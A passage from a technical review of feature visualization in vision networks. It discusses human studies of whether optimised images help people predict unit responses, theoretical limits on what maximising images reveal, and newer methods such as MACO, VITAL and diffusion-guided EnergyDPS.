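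So the experiment doesn't support the claim that optimised images are better at showing causes, but it doesn't show that they are worse either. People did much better with photographs in the earlier task, and that advantage disappeared here. We would expect this if some of the advantage came from things like the boats, which help people choose between two different photographs but not decide which part of one photograph matters.

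Another possibility is that the new task was too difficult to reveal differences. Even the blurred photographs, which indicate the most important area, gave no advantage. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. The covered square is also imprecise, because it has a fixed size and may hide only part of what the channel responds to. In some trials the two copies produced similar activations, and participants tended to do better when the activations differed more.

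### Other networks and less extreme photographs

InceptionV1 might be unusual, and larger networks could be easier to understand if they have enough channels to give each feature its own. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) therefore ran the original task on nine networks in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*. The networks ranged in size from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Two of the others had learned from 400 million captioned images instead of about a million labelled photographs.

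More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers, of which 76,000 passed all the quality checks. The researchers tested at least 84 randomly chosen units (channels, in the convolutional networks) per network, and 30 people judged each unit.

With photographs as references, people scored about 80% for every network, though slightly lower for the newer ConvNeXt and transformer networks than for InceptionV1. Idealised images were less helpful than photographs in every comparison. The gap was smallest for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples. Idealised images helped significantly more there than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but still far less than photographs.

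The idealised images may have been at a disadvantage in the other networks because researchers had developed the method mainly on InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the number of steps and the strength of the diversity term for each network, but did not adjust every setting. They found no generally accepted method for transformers, so they compared the two kinds of image only in convolutional networks.

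The results were worse when the researchers made the task slightly harder. The original version uses the most extreme photographs in the dataset. For two networks, the researchers instead chose the strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile, so that only about 1 in 100 photographs activated the unit more. This is still a strong response, but accuracy fell sharply with photographs and almost to 50% with idealised images.

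One possible explanation is that the units respond to one thing at their highest activations and to something else at slightly lower ones. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth one, which makes a sudden change less likely but doesn't exclude it. Whatever the reason, people learned little from the references about responses outside the top 1%. Most of the entries in a semantic dictionary are likely to be such responses, since an ordinary photograph seldom contains what activates a channel most strongly.

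### Choosing by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object that people can solve the original task without understanding the unit. In the invented trial, the teapot obviously belongs with the plates, so a participant can rule it out and choose the cat without noticing any stripes. Some participants had told Borowski and colleagues that they did this.

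To measure the effect, Colin and colleagues repeated trials for two of the nine networks but replaced the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of the ranking, number 25,000 out of 50,000. These photographs should give almost no information about what activates the unit, so people who relied on understanding the unit should have scored 50%.

| Network | Participants | Accuracy without useful positive references | 95% interval | Original accuracy |
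|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 62 | 60.0% | 58.1–62.0% | 83% |
| ViT-B/32, a transformer | 46 | 53.6% | 51.3–55.9% | 80% |

Both scores are significantly above 50%, and they differ from each other. ResNet-50 scores 23 points above its new baseline and the transformer about 26, so Colin and colleagues conclude that the original ranking reverses.

The reversal depends on subtracting the baselines. Suppose instead that participants either understand a unit and answer correctly, or use elimination and succeed at the baseline rate. They would then understand the unit in (83 − 60) / (100 − 60), or 57.5%, of trials for ResNet-50 and (80 − 53.6) / (100 − 53.6), or 56.9%, for the transformer, which is practically a tie. Either way, small differences between networks in the original scores mean very little.

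The comparison between idealised images and photographs is more reliable. In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues also tried the task with a single strongly activating reference and no weakly activating ones, so participants had nothing to compare the teapot with. They still did better with photographs (73% correct) than with idealised images (64%). The gap was 9 points, much smaller than the 19 points with nine references on each side. Elimination may account for some of the difference, since it is probably easier with photographs of plates than with abstract patterns. The 64% score also shows that one idealised image is informative on its own.

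People could still have matched photographs by their general subject. Zimmermann and colleagues found that the references in their covering task seldom had the same ImageNet label as the test photograph. But ImageNet has separate labels for many breeds of dog, so photographs with different labels can look very similar. Neither problem affects the covering task's result, a small benefit from every kind of image, because the task's two options are copies of the same photograph and it has no weakly activating references.

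### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two photographs with two tasks that participants could not solve by ruling out a wrong option. Because many single channels are polysemantic, they instead tested directions that sparse autoencoders had learned from the last layer of each of six transformers. For each direction, participants saw an idealised image, nine photographs and nine heatmaps showing where the direction was active.

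In the pointing task, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be. The score depends on a heatmap of that photograph. If p is the proportion of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and m is the proportion with a value below the heatmap's average, the score is

0.5 × p / m if p is below m, and 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m) otherwise.

If 80% of a heatmap's pixels are below average, a click on a pixel higher than 90% of the others scores 0.75, and a click on one higher than 40% scores 0.25. A pixel with an average value scores 0.5, which Colin and colleagues treat as chance. But random clicks on this heatmap would average 0.35, and they would average 0.5 only if half the pixels were below average. People also don't click at random. As in the covering task, someone who always clicked on the main object might do quite well without any references,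 and the researchers report no comparison with that strategy.

In the describing task, participants wrote what they thought the feature was. The researchers measured how similar different people's descriptions were, and used CLIP to measure how well each description matched the feature's photographs. After quality checks, the two tasks yielded about 13,400 answers from 377 people.

Two of the networks had learned from labelled photographs. The other four are foundation models, which learn from large collections of images for use in many different tasks. The table gives the pointing scores as percentages, calculated with two kinds of heatmap from the same clicks:

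| Network | Pointing, main heatmaps | Pointing, second method | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S, labelled photographs | 80.3 | 69.2 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B, labelled photographs | 86.0 | 73.8 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

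ViT-B, which is about the same size as the foundation models, did best in both pointing columns and in agreement. With the second kind of heatmap, however, its lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and the smaller ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The low scores of DINOv2 and SigLIP are therefore better supported than the general claim that foundation models are harder to understand.

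Confidence was a poor indicator of understanding, as in Zhang and colleagues' study of groups. People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest main pointing score and the lowest agreement.

Networks whose features were active in small areas tended to score higher on both tasks. A network's accuracy at classifying images didn't correlate significantly with its score on either task, but with only six networks, a real relationship could easily go undetected. The results support the main conclusion of Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), that newer and more capable networks aren't automatically easier to understand, and the method avoids the flaw in theirs. The results add no evidence on how idealised images compare with photographs, because every participant saw both.

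### Channels, directions and whole vectors

In the first three papers, nearly all the reference images illustrate one channel, or an equivalent single unit, averaged over the whole image, so the experiments are a fairly direct test of the pictures in a semantic dictionary. Each picture in an activation grid or atlas shows the combined activity of hundreds of channels, and Borowski and colleagues left combinations of units for future work. A picture of a whole vector might be easier to use, because it should be less ambiguous than a picture of a polysemantic channel, or harder, because it has to show several things at once.

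The directions that Colin and colleagues tested are closer to whole vectors, but each is still only part of one. Their autoencoders use 38 directions to approximate the vector for a single patch, and a person who understands each direction separately might still not be able to work out what the combination represents.

The original task could be adapted to test whole vectors. Participants would see the idealised image for a vector from one photograph, then choose which of two patches from other photographs produces a vector in a more similar direction. A second group would see the patches whose vectors are most similar to the original vector instead of the idealised image. Both options should show the same general subject, such as two dogs' heads, so that participants can't rule one out by its subject alone.

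The combined interfaces of 2018 also show where a channel fired and how it affected the output, so testing them would require a different task. None of these four papers gave participants attributions to a category or asked them to explain a classification. Someone who does poorly with a channel's picture alone might do better with a heatmap showing that the channel fired on the puppy's ear. The same heatmap could also accompany reference photographs, so the two kinds of image would have to be compared again inside the interface.

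## Whether the images describe how a network processes photographs

An idealised image can help a person guess which photographs excite a channel, even if it excites that channel in a way that no photograph does. Gradient ascent changes the image in whatever way raises the channel's activation, which may involve pathways through the network that photographs never use. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that they could build networks whose visualizations were unrelated to the networks' behaviour on photographs. Because an altered network is weak evidence about ordinary ones, they also tested an unaltered InceptionV1 and worked out what a maximising image can guarantee in principle.

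### Comparing activations layer by layer

If an idealised image for "airliner" shows how InceptionV1 recognises airliners, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of airliners do. Geirhos and colleagues tested this with images optimised for category output units, because it is clear in advance what those units should respond to. They picked ten ImageNet categories at random, made ten images for each, and left out photographs that the network misclassified.

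Researchers compared the activations at 138 layers and sub-layers using Spearman's rank correlation, which depends on the order of the activations, not their size. For example, the lists (9, 0, 4) and (90, 1, 7) have a correlation of 1 because their values are in the same order. This measure is suitable because idealised images usually produce much stronger activations than photographs.

A raw correlation is hard to judge, since photographs of one category also differ from one another. Geirhos and colleagues therefore rescaled it for each layer:

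(v − d) / (s − d)

Here s is the average correlation between two photographs of the same category, d is the average for photographs of different categories, and v is the average between an idealised image and photographs of its own category. With invented values of s = 0.5, d = 0.3 and v = 0.32, the score is 0.02 / 0.2 = 0.1. A score of 1 means the idealised image resembles photographs of its category as much as they resemble each other, and a score of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of something else would.

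The score was close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. In those earlier layers, the activations for an idealised cat were no more similar to those for a photographed cat than the activations for a photographed pizza were. Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images.

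The rise in similarity near the end is only weak evidence that the network processes these images as it does photographs. The search looks for images that increase the category's output, so some similarity just before the output is expected, and different activations in earlier layers can produce similar ones in late layers.

The low scores matter less in the earliest layers than in the middle ones. Early layers detect edges and textures, and Geirhos and colleagues accept that an idealised image may differ from photographs in these details. The middle layers are supposed to detect parts of objects, and an image of a cat should share those parts with photographs of cats.

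Even there, a low score can have more than one explanation. The correlation compares activations position by position, so an image that repeats a cat's face all over will match a photograph of one cat poorly, even if both activate the same channels. It also counts every unit equally. Suppose only a wing channel raises the "airliner" logit, but most photographs of airliners also contain sky, cloud and runway. An image of wings on a blank background would activate that channel and still get a low score. Averaging each channel over all positions, and weighting it by its attribution to the logit, would test more directly whether generated images and photographs raise the logit through the same channels.

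An anonymous reviewer asked whether the images failed only because they are unlike the network's training data. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recalculated s and d with photographs from two other datasets. ImageNet-V2 has the same categories as ImageNet, but standard classifiers are 10 to 15% less accurate on it. NINCO has only categories that ImageNet lacks. In both datasets, photographs of the same category still resembled each other much more than idealised images resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers.

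They infer that an ordinary shift away from the training data can't explain the result, though a much larger shift might. But they compared unfamiliar photographs with other unfamiliar photographs. Comparing ImageNet-V2 photographs with original ImageNet photographs of the same category would have addressed the reviewer's question more directly.

Passing the check wouldn't make an image trustworthy either. In an example from Geirhos and colleagues, a unit responds to grass, and all the cows in the training photographs stand on grass. A realistic image of cows on grass would pass the check, even though the unit doesn't respond to the cows. An image of grass alone would describe the unit better but might well score lower.

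### What a maximum and a minimum leave open

The theoretical argument assumes a perfect search that finds the images that activate a unit most and least. The question is how much these two images reveal about the unit's response to any other image. The argument doesn't depend on how the network processes an image.

Consider two units that receive a single pixel with a brightness x between 0 and 1:

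| Brightness | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both units have their minimum at black and their maximum at white, so their visualizations are identical. At medium grey, however, A outputs 0.1 and B outputs 0.9. Someone with only the visualizations would have to make the same prediction for both units, and would be wrong by at least 0.4 for one of them. A very small network can compute either unit, since A is 0.2x + 1.6 ReLU(x − 0.5) and B is 1.8x − 1.6 ReLU(x − 0.5).

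Geirhos and colleagues use a more extreme pair of units. One stays at its minimum until halfway and then climbs, while the other climbs to its maximum by halfway and stays there, so the two differ by their entire range at the midpoint.

From this they prove a general theorem. Let Φ(f) contain everything that a perfect visualization of a unit f could provide: the minimising image, the maximising image, and the unit's activation for each. Let D be any rule that turns this information into a prediction for every possible image. Then for every f there is a unit f′ of the same class, with the same visualization, for which

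‖f′ − D(Φ(f′))‖∞ ≥ (f′max − f′min) / 2

Someone who ignores the pictures and always predicts the value halfway between the minimum and the maximum is never wrong by more than half the difference between them. Any rule for predicting the value from the pictures is wrong by at least that much on some image. So no way of interpreting the pictures can guarantee a smaller error than ignoring them.

The result depends on what one already knows about the unit:

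| What is known about the unit | Can one predict its activation, even approximately? | Can one tell whether it is nearer the maximum or the minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No |
| It belongs to a neural network, trained or not | No | No |
| It is piecewise affine (made of flat or sloping straight pieces) | No | No |
| It is monotonic (brighter pixels never lower it, or never raise it) | No | No |
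| It is convex (it never rises above a straight line between two of its values) | No | No |
| Its steepest possible slope | No | Only if that slope is small |
| It is affine (a weighted sum plus a constant), with several inputs | No | No |
| It is affine, with one input | Yes | Yes |
| It is constant | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means the prediction works for every unit of that class. For convex units, the error is guaranteed to be at least a quarter of the range, instead of half.

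An affine unit with one input can be predicted from its values at two points, because two points determine a straight line. Two points are not enough when there are two pixels, x₁ and x₂. The units x₁ and 1 − x₂ both give 0 at (0, 1) and 1 at (1, 0), so those two pictures can serve as the minimum and maximum of either unit. At (1, 1), however, the first gives 1 and the second gives 0.

The entry for affine units with several inputs depends on limiting each pixel to values between 0 and 1. If the search instead holds the length of the input vector constant, as Erhan and colleagues did, the best image for an affine unit is proportional to the unit's weights, which are most of what one needs to predict the unit's output. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that regularisation might have a similar benefit. So constraints on the search can make an image more informative as well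 as less noisy.

### How far the argument reaches

The theorem proves that a misleading unit with the same visualization exists, but not that training would ever produce one. Geirhos and colleagues point out that their counterexamples are simple enough for a network to learn. How often ordinary training produces such units is an open question, and they expect it to be hard to answer.

The row for trained networks is also less restrictive than it sounds, because it covers any network that fits some set of data as well as possible, and the data can be chosen to suit the proof. The proof uses inputs spread evenly over all possible pixel values, so almost all full-sized images would be noise. Training on photographs might exclude many of the awkward units. The theorem also concerns the error on the worst possible image, whereas most people want to predict the response to photographs.

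People predict channels' responses from idealised images better than chance. Geirhos and colleagues reply that this doesn't contradict the theorem, since a person's guesses may happen to suit the units in the experiment and would then fail on other units. That is true, but if those other units rarely occur in trained networks, the failures matter little in practice. The stronger objection is that nobody can tell in advance which kind of unit they are looking at. Zimmermann and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply for photographs that produced slightly less extreme responses, which suggests that the problem isn't confined to invented functions.

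The theory also implies that people should find units easier to interpret the closer they are to affine. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on 84 units of InceptionV1, using Zimmermann and colleagues' scores for how well people understood each one. They started from 20 strongly activating photographs per unit and measured how much the gradient changed direction between steps of the search. For an affine unit, the direction never changes. People understood units better when the gradient changed direction less at the very start, with a correlation of −0.36. The relation weakened when the researchers included all 512 steps, and a different measure of the path's straightness showed no relation. They describe the evidence as very preliminary.

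The same argument applies to photographs. Two units can share their five or ten most activating photographs and respond differently to all other images, so the theorem is no reason to prefer dataset examples to idealised images. Photographs do pass the layer-by-layer check, but only because it tests whether the network processes an image as it processes photographs.

The check tested only output units, so it is indirect evidence about activation vectors. An image for a vector in mixed4c has to excite a particular pattern across 512 channels, which constrains the search more than a single output does. There are also fewer layers in which its processing can diverge from that of photographs. But mixed4c is the fifth of InceptionV1's nine modules, and the layers leading to it are in the part of the network where the category images scored close to 0. The check could be adapted by comparing the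 idealised image with the photograph that supplied the vector, layer by layer, within the patch that can affect the chosen position. The relevant comparison would be in the layers below the target layer, so the target layer's geometry would no longer settle the question.

Geirhos and colleagues recommend using idealised images to explore a network rather than to confirm hypotheses about it. They also advise combining the images with other methods, including examining photographs from the dataset, as the Distill articles already did. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, for example, compared the images for their concept directions with the photographs closest to those directions and found similar patterns in both.

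Agreement of this kind helps, but interventions are a more independent test. When researchers pasted a baseball beside a whale, or removed the saw detector from a game-playing network, they measured how the network responded to ordinary images. The result didn't depend on whether the original visualization had activated the network the way ordinary images do, so a visualization that fails that check can still suggest a correct hypothesis.

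### Keeping the image close to photographs

Starting the search from a photograph should make the network process the result more naturally. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) presents a method of this sort, along with its results on the check. The search maximises

(activation of the target) − λ × (distance between the image's activations and the photograph's at an earlier layer)

The program applies the same random crop to both images before measuring the distance. The image drifts towards an ordinary visualization when λ is 0 and hardly changes when λ is very large.

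*Feature Accentuation* reports Pearson correlations averaged over all layers. Ordinary visualizations again did badly. At a moderate λ, the new images correlated with photographs of the target category even better than those photographs did with each other. This is partly because the second term of the score keeps the image's early-layer activations close to those of a real photograph. A very large λ gave very high correlations in early layers but lower ones in later layers, where the image has to resemble the target category and not just its starting photograph.

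A natural-looking result can still mislead. When the search started from a photograph of an iguana and raised the "school bus" logit, it added parts of a school bus, although the network had detected nothing like a bus in the photograph. The article proposes masking the image with an attribution map, so that changes show only where the photograph already contained evidence for the target. It also notes that an image may need to differ from the original to expose a false association, and the distance term discourages such differences. This is a good reason not to treat a high score on the check as the goal.

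In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) start from noise but match the image's activations to those of reference photographs. For each channel, they sort the activations over all positions and compare the sorted lists. Suppose a channel's activations at four positions are 0, 0, 1 and 9 in a photograph. A repetitive image that produces 9 everywhere has a mean squared error of 56.5. An image that produces 9, 0, 0 and 1 has an error of 0, because the sorted lists are identical. The method therefore penalizes repeating the same object across the image, but doesn't fix where the object goes.

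They also ran a simple test that bears on the check by Geirhos and colleagues. They gave each category's image back to the network and recorded whether it chose that category:

| Network | Standard method of 2017 | MACO | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 21.3% | 29.4% | 99.9% |
| DenseNet121 | 15.5% | 9.2% | 99.9% |
| ConvNeXt | 60.1% | 66.1% | 100.0% |
| ViT-L-16, a transformer | 25.3% | 44.3% | 99.8% |

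The low figures are surprising because the search had raised the logit of the category that the network failed to choose. The search must have raised some other category's logit even further. Görgün and colleagues attribute this to irrelevant features in the images.

VITAL's success is harder to interpret because its reference photographs come from the category being visualized. If those photographs all show cows on grass, the objective rewards images that include both. For hidden units, Görgün and colleagues reduce this problem by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, so grass counts for less if it doesn't affect the unit's response. But a good score on the layer-by-layer check would mean less for VITAL than for other methods, because its objective already rewards activations like those of photographs.

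Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that earlier methods produce images that either stray from natural images or fail to activate the feature. They look for a balance between staying close to natural images and activating the feature.

### Units that respond when something is missing

A maximising image can also be accurate and leave out half of what a unit does. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, studied units that respond more strongly when something is absent. By their definition, a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an image lowers the unit's activation:

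f(image with the concept) < f(image without it)

A feature can lower a unit's activation if its weight is negative and something else activates the unit. Suppose channel a detects the coat of an Irish setter, channel b detects the snout of a Sussex spaniel, and a unit in the next layer computes a − b. If a setter produces a = 5 and b = 0, the unit's activation is 5. Adding a spaniel's snout that raises b to 3 lowers the activation to 2.

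If a responds to setters and b to spaniels, the image that maximises a − b contains as much setter as possible and no spaniel. The image that maximises a alone might look the same. A semantic dictionary would then show no difference between the two units, although only the a − b unit helps to tell the breeds apart. Readers can't infer anything from the missing spaniel snout, because the picture also lacks cars, teapots and nearly everything else.

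Hesse and colleagues propose minimising the unit's activation as well. For a − b, the minimising image shows the spaniel's snout. The search has to use the value before ReLU, because ReLU outputs zero both for an image that strongly suppresses the unit and for one that merely fails to excite it. Olah and colleagues had already made minimising images in 2017, but Hesse and colleagues suggest interpreting them as showing what must be absent for a unit to activate, which is new.

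A small network trained to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel shows the effect. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from a channel for red and blue and a negative weight from a channel for green. The patches that activated this output most contained only red and blue pixels, which don't distinguish the two categories. Green appeared only in the patches that activated it least.

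To look for absences in ImageNet classifiers, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that most activated each unit in the last layer before the classification. They pasted a patch 48 pixels wide into a random corner and measured the average activation again:

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
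| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16, a transformer | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In the two convolutional networks, the least activating patches lowered the average by 68% and 83%, compared with about 10% for random patches. The random patches serve as a control because any pasted square makes an image look odd. In the transformer, the effect was smaller, and even the most activating patches slightly lowered the average.

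The definition is broad enough that almost any unit with negative weights will encode the absence of something, so the size of these drops matters more than their existence. The drops show that suppression is strong in the convolutional networks, but not how much it contributes to correct classifications. Hesse and colleagues address its contribution with examples, such as a channel that matters for Border collies and responds least to patches of Leonbergers, a large breed. This would help the network separate the two breeds.

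Hesse and colleagues' experiment with skin lesions shows that looking only for what is present can miss evidence a classifier takes from what is absent. They trained a classifier on images in which every benign lesion had a coloured patch beside it and no malignant one did. During training, they penalised the "benign" output for relying on the patch. The classifier then recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch, but only 17% when they added one. It had learned to treat the absence of a patch as evidence of malignancy. An idealised image for "malignant" would be unlikely to reveal this, because a patch would lower its score. When they also penalised the "malignant" output for relying on the patch, accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose to 43%.

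Activation vectors have the same limitation. Their entries in InceptionV1 come after ReLU, so a 0 may mean that nothing excited the channel or that something strongly suppressed it. A positive entry may be high partly because something is missing from the input. An idealised image for the vector can show what excites those channels together, but it leaves out many things, and a reader can't tell which of them had to be absent.

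## Images for the learned features of DINOv3

A channel that responds to several unrelated things is hard to show in one picture, and optimised images often don't look much like photographs. Zhou and colleagues tried to solve both problems by visualising directions that a second network had learned, rather than single channels, and by using a diffusion model to keep the images natural.

Zhou and colleagues studied a convolutional version of DINOv3, a family of vision encoders from Meta. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, 2025) describes training without manual labels, so the network has no output categories that could help identify what its hidden layers detect. Zhou and colleagues call their version "ResNeXt Large", but they presumably mean ConvNeXt-Large, because the convolutional models listed in *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) are all ConvNeXts. The layer they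 chose has 768 channels and a 16 by 16 grid of positions.

### Learned features in place of channels

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an activation vector into a few scores, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the vector from them. Suppose a layer has two channels, and the autoencoder has learned three directions: (1, 0) for floppy ears, (0, 1) for car wheels and (0.6, 0.8) for water. Given the activation vector (3, 4), it works like this:

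1. The encoder scores each direction. If it simply takes dot products, ears get 3, wheels get 4, and water gets 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.
2. It keeps the highest scores and sets the others to zero. If it keeps only one, water stays at 5.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining score by its direction and adds the results. Here that gives 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), the original vector.

The autoencoder detects water in the patch, whereas someone who looked at the channels separately would conclude that the patch contained an ear and a wheel. Researchers call each learned direction, together with its score, a feature, and there can be many more features than channels.

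But (3, 4) also equals 3 times the ear direction plus 4 times the wheel direction. The autoencoder represents it as water because it is limited to one direction, so the result depends on the assumption that few features are present at a time.

Zhou and colleagues trained on a million ImageNet images and kept 64 features at each position. They stopped training when the reconstructions accounted for 85% of the variation in the layer's activations. The features don't capture the other 15%, so their images won't show it.

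Their network, which they call a transcoder, is a sparse autoencoder whose encoder takes in a window of neighbouring positions. "Transcoder" usually means a network that predicts the output of one part of a model from its input. Because the encoder here takes in a window, a feature's score at one position can depend on the activation vectors around it. An image optimised for the score shows what the encoder responds to, which may differ from what makes the activation vector point along the decoder's direction.

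To get one number per image, they add 0.3 times the feature's highest score at any position to 0.7 times its average over all 256 positions. A feature that scores 16 at every position gets 16, about the same as one that scores 53 at a single position and zero elsewhere. They report that this mixture produced fewer repetitive textures than the highest score alone, which is a little surprising, since repeating the pattern across an image raises the average.

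Two other studies bear on whether learned features are better subjects for visualization than channels. In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026) optimised images for channels and learned features inside Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator. One channel produced a mixture of eyes, noses, paws and feathers. One learned feature produced human figures, and another produced coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right. The dataset images that most activated the strokes feature shared no object or texture, only a diagonal composition that a viewer could easily miss without the optimised image.

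However, they judged the results by eye, and their searches collapsed into noise unless they started from an image that the generator had made with the same feature amplified. Some of the clarity may come from that starting image.

A sparse autoencoder doesn't help with every network. It greatly improved the images that Yamauchi and colleagues made for transformers, but it made the results worse for two convolutional networks. The share of images that the classifier put in the original category fell from 92% to 83% for ResNet-50, and from 79% to 48% for a ResNet-50 trained with the original DINO method. The DINOv3 network here is also convolutional, so a sparse autoencoder might not have improved its images.

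### Fixing the strength of every wave

Whatever the target, the search needs a constraint that keeps its images similar to photographs. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied the 2017 method to a vision transformer and found that it put much more energy into high frequencies than photographs contain. They didn't observe this in older networks. Their method, MACO, therefore prevents the search from changing the strength of each frequency.

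Each wave in an image has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its light and dark bands fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet and optimises only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r e^(iφ))

Here r is the fixed list of magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, and F⁻¹ converts the waves into pixels. Fel and colleagues adjusted phase because experiments on human vision suggest that people recognise objects mainly by phase.

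The toy unit with weights (4, −2, 4, −2), which responds more strongly to alternating pixels than to brightness, shows the effect. Suppose photographs have an average brightness of 5 and an average alternation of 0.2. The search is then limited to (5.2, 4.8, 5.2, 4.8), which gives an output of 22.4, and (4.8, 5.2, 4.8, 5.2), which gives 17.6. It can't increase the alternation beyond 0.2, whereas ordinary gradient ascent would keep increasing it.

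The same constraint rules out some real photographs. A clear sky has weaker high frequencies than average and a close-up of woven cloth has stronger ones, so MACO can't reproduce either exactly. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image, especially one that exposes a false association, may need to depart from the natural frequencies.

In a test of MACO, 174 people did the covering task, choosing between two copies of a photograph with different parts hidden. The units came from the output layers of three networks. People who saw MACO's images chose correctly significantly more often than people who saw images from the 2017 method, who did not do significantly better than people who saw no images. This is good evidence that MACO's images help people understand category units, but the study didn't include hidden features, whose images have no familiar category to resemble.

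### Matching real activations

VITAL lets the frequencies vary and instead matches the image's activations to those of reference photographs. For a hidden unit, Görgün and colleagues cut training photographs into patches and take the ones that activate the unit most, with no more than one per photograph. Their relevance weighting also works for learned directions.

A different network, CLIP, recognised the intended category in 66.6% of VITAL's images for ResNet50, compared with 12.9% of MACO's and 69.1% of real photographs. In a study with 58 people, participants' free descriptions of VITAL's category images were also considerably closer to the right category.

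These differences are large, but the reference photographs already show the category, so CLIP and human viewers could name it even if ResNet50 relies on only a small part of what they see.

MACO's poor result here also contrasts with its developers' own tests, in which six other classifiers recognised between 82% and 97% of the images that MACO made for a ResNet. Both results could be correct, since the networks and settings differ, but a method's performance evidently depends a great deal on who sets it up.

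### Steering an image generator

A diffusion model captures what images look like in much more detail than a list of frequencies does. One way to use it is to search for a text prompt whose generated images activate the feature. DiffExplainer places a few adjustable vectors, which needn't correspond to real words, after "photo of" and changes them by gradient ascent. DEXTER, a related method, searches for actual words.

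Both methods can only find images that some prompt would produce. This matters little for a category such as "goldfish", but a hidden feature may respond to a texture or arrangement that no prompt describes well. Zhou and colleagues tested DEXTER on a DINOv3 feature that seems to respond to wing-like shapes. DEXTER's best image reached an activation of 1.4, while the other methods reached about 15. Zhou and colleagues say DEXTER fails frequently, but they give figures for only this feature.

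EnergyDPS, their own method, does without a prompt:

1. Start from random noise.
2. Have the diffusion model estimate the clean image hidden in the noise.
3. Run that estimate through DINOv3 and the transcoder, and compute the feature's activation.
4. Remove a little of the noise, and also shift the image in the direction that raises the activation.
5. Repeat from step 2 until no noise is left.

If the activation exceeds a preset cap, the program skips the shift for that step. The program uses the same off-the-shelf diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, for every feature.

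### Three candidate images

EnergyDPS aims to draw images with probabilities proportional to

p(x) · exp(β s(x))

The weight of an image x is how common it is among natural images, p(x), multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the feature's activation, s(x). β sets how strongly the activation affects this weight. At β = 0, the result is ordinary natural images. As β grows, the most activating images dominate, as in activation maximisation.

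Suppose only three images exist. A lawn makes up 90% of natural images and doesn't activate the feature. A tennis ball makes up 9.97% and has an activation of 4. A noise-like pattern makes up 0.03% and has an activation of 8. At β = 1, the lawn's weight is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, the ball's is 0.0997 × e⁴ = 5.44, and the pattern's is 0.0003 × e⁸ = 0.89. Dividing each by the total of 7.24 gives the shares below. The last column shows the shares if we instead keep only the images with an activation above 3, in their natural proportions.

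| Image | Natural share | Activation | Share at β = 1 | Share at β = 2 | Share with a threshold of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 90% | 0 | 12.4% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Tennis ball | 9.97% | 4 | 75.2% | 10.0% | 99.7% |
| Noise-like pattern | 0.03% | 8 | 12.4% | 89.9% | 0.3% |

Zhou and colleagues prove that the shares given by β differ as little as possible from the natural ones for a given average activation. They measure the difference by KL divergence, the average logarithm of how many times more common each image has become. In this example, β = 1 and the threshold both give an average activation of about 4, but the divergence is 2.02 for β = 1 and 2.30 for the threshold.

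The paper measures interpretability by this divergence, but a viewer might well judge the images differently. With β = 1, about one image in eight is the noise-like pattern, compared with one in 330 with the threshold. So the theorem doesn't guarantee fewer strange images. In practice, EnergyDPS has to rely on moderate guidance and on the diffusion model making such patterns extremely improbable.

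A better argument for the formula is that it covers a range of activations. Images chosen by a threshold tend to lie just above it, and a small change to the threshold can replace many of them. The single most activating image shows only the top of the range. For one DINOv3 feature, EnergyDPS produced green, court-like surfaces with white lines at low activations and tennis balls at high ones. Someone who saw only the most activating image would call the feature a ball detector and miss the court. This fits the finding by Zimmermann and colleagues that people who study a unit's strongest examples predict its slightly weaker responses poorly.

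The algorithm also only approximates the formula. Sampling images in exactly the right proportions would require a correction at each noise level that is generally impossible to compute. EnergyDPS instead uses the gradient from the estimated clean image, which works for any feature without further training but may give different proportions.

### One hundred features

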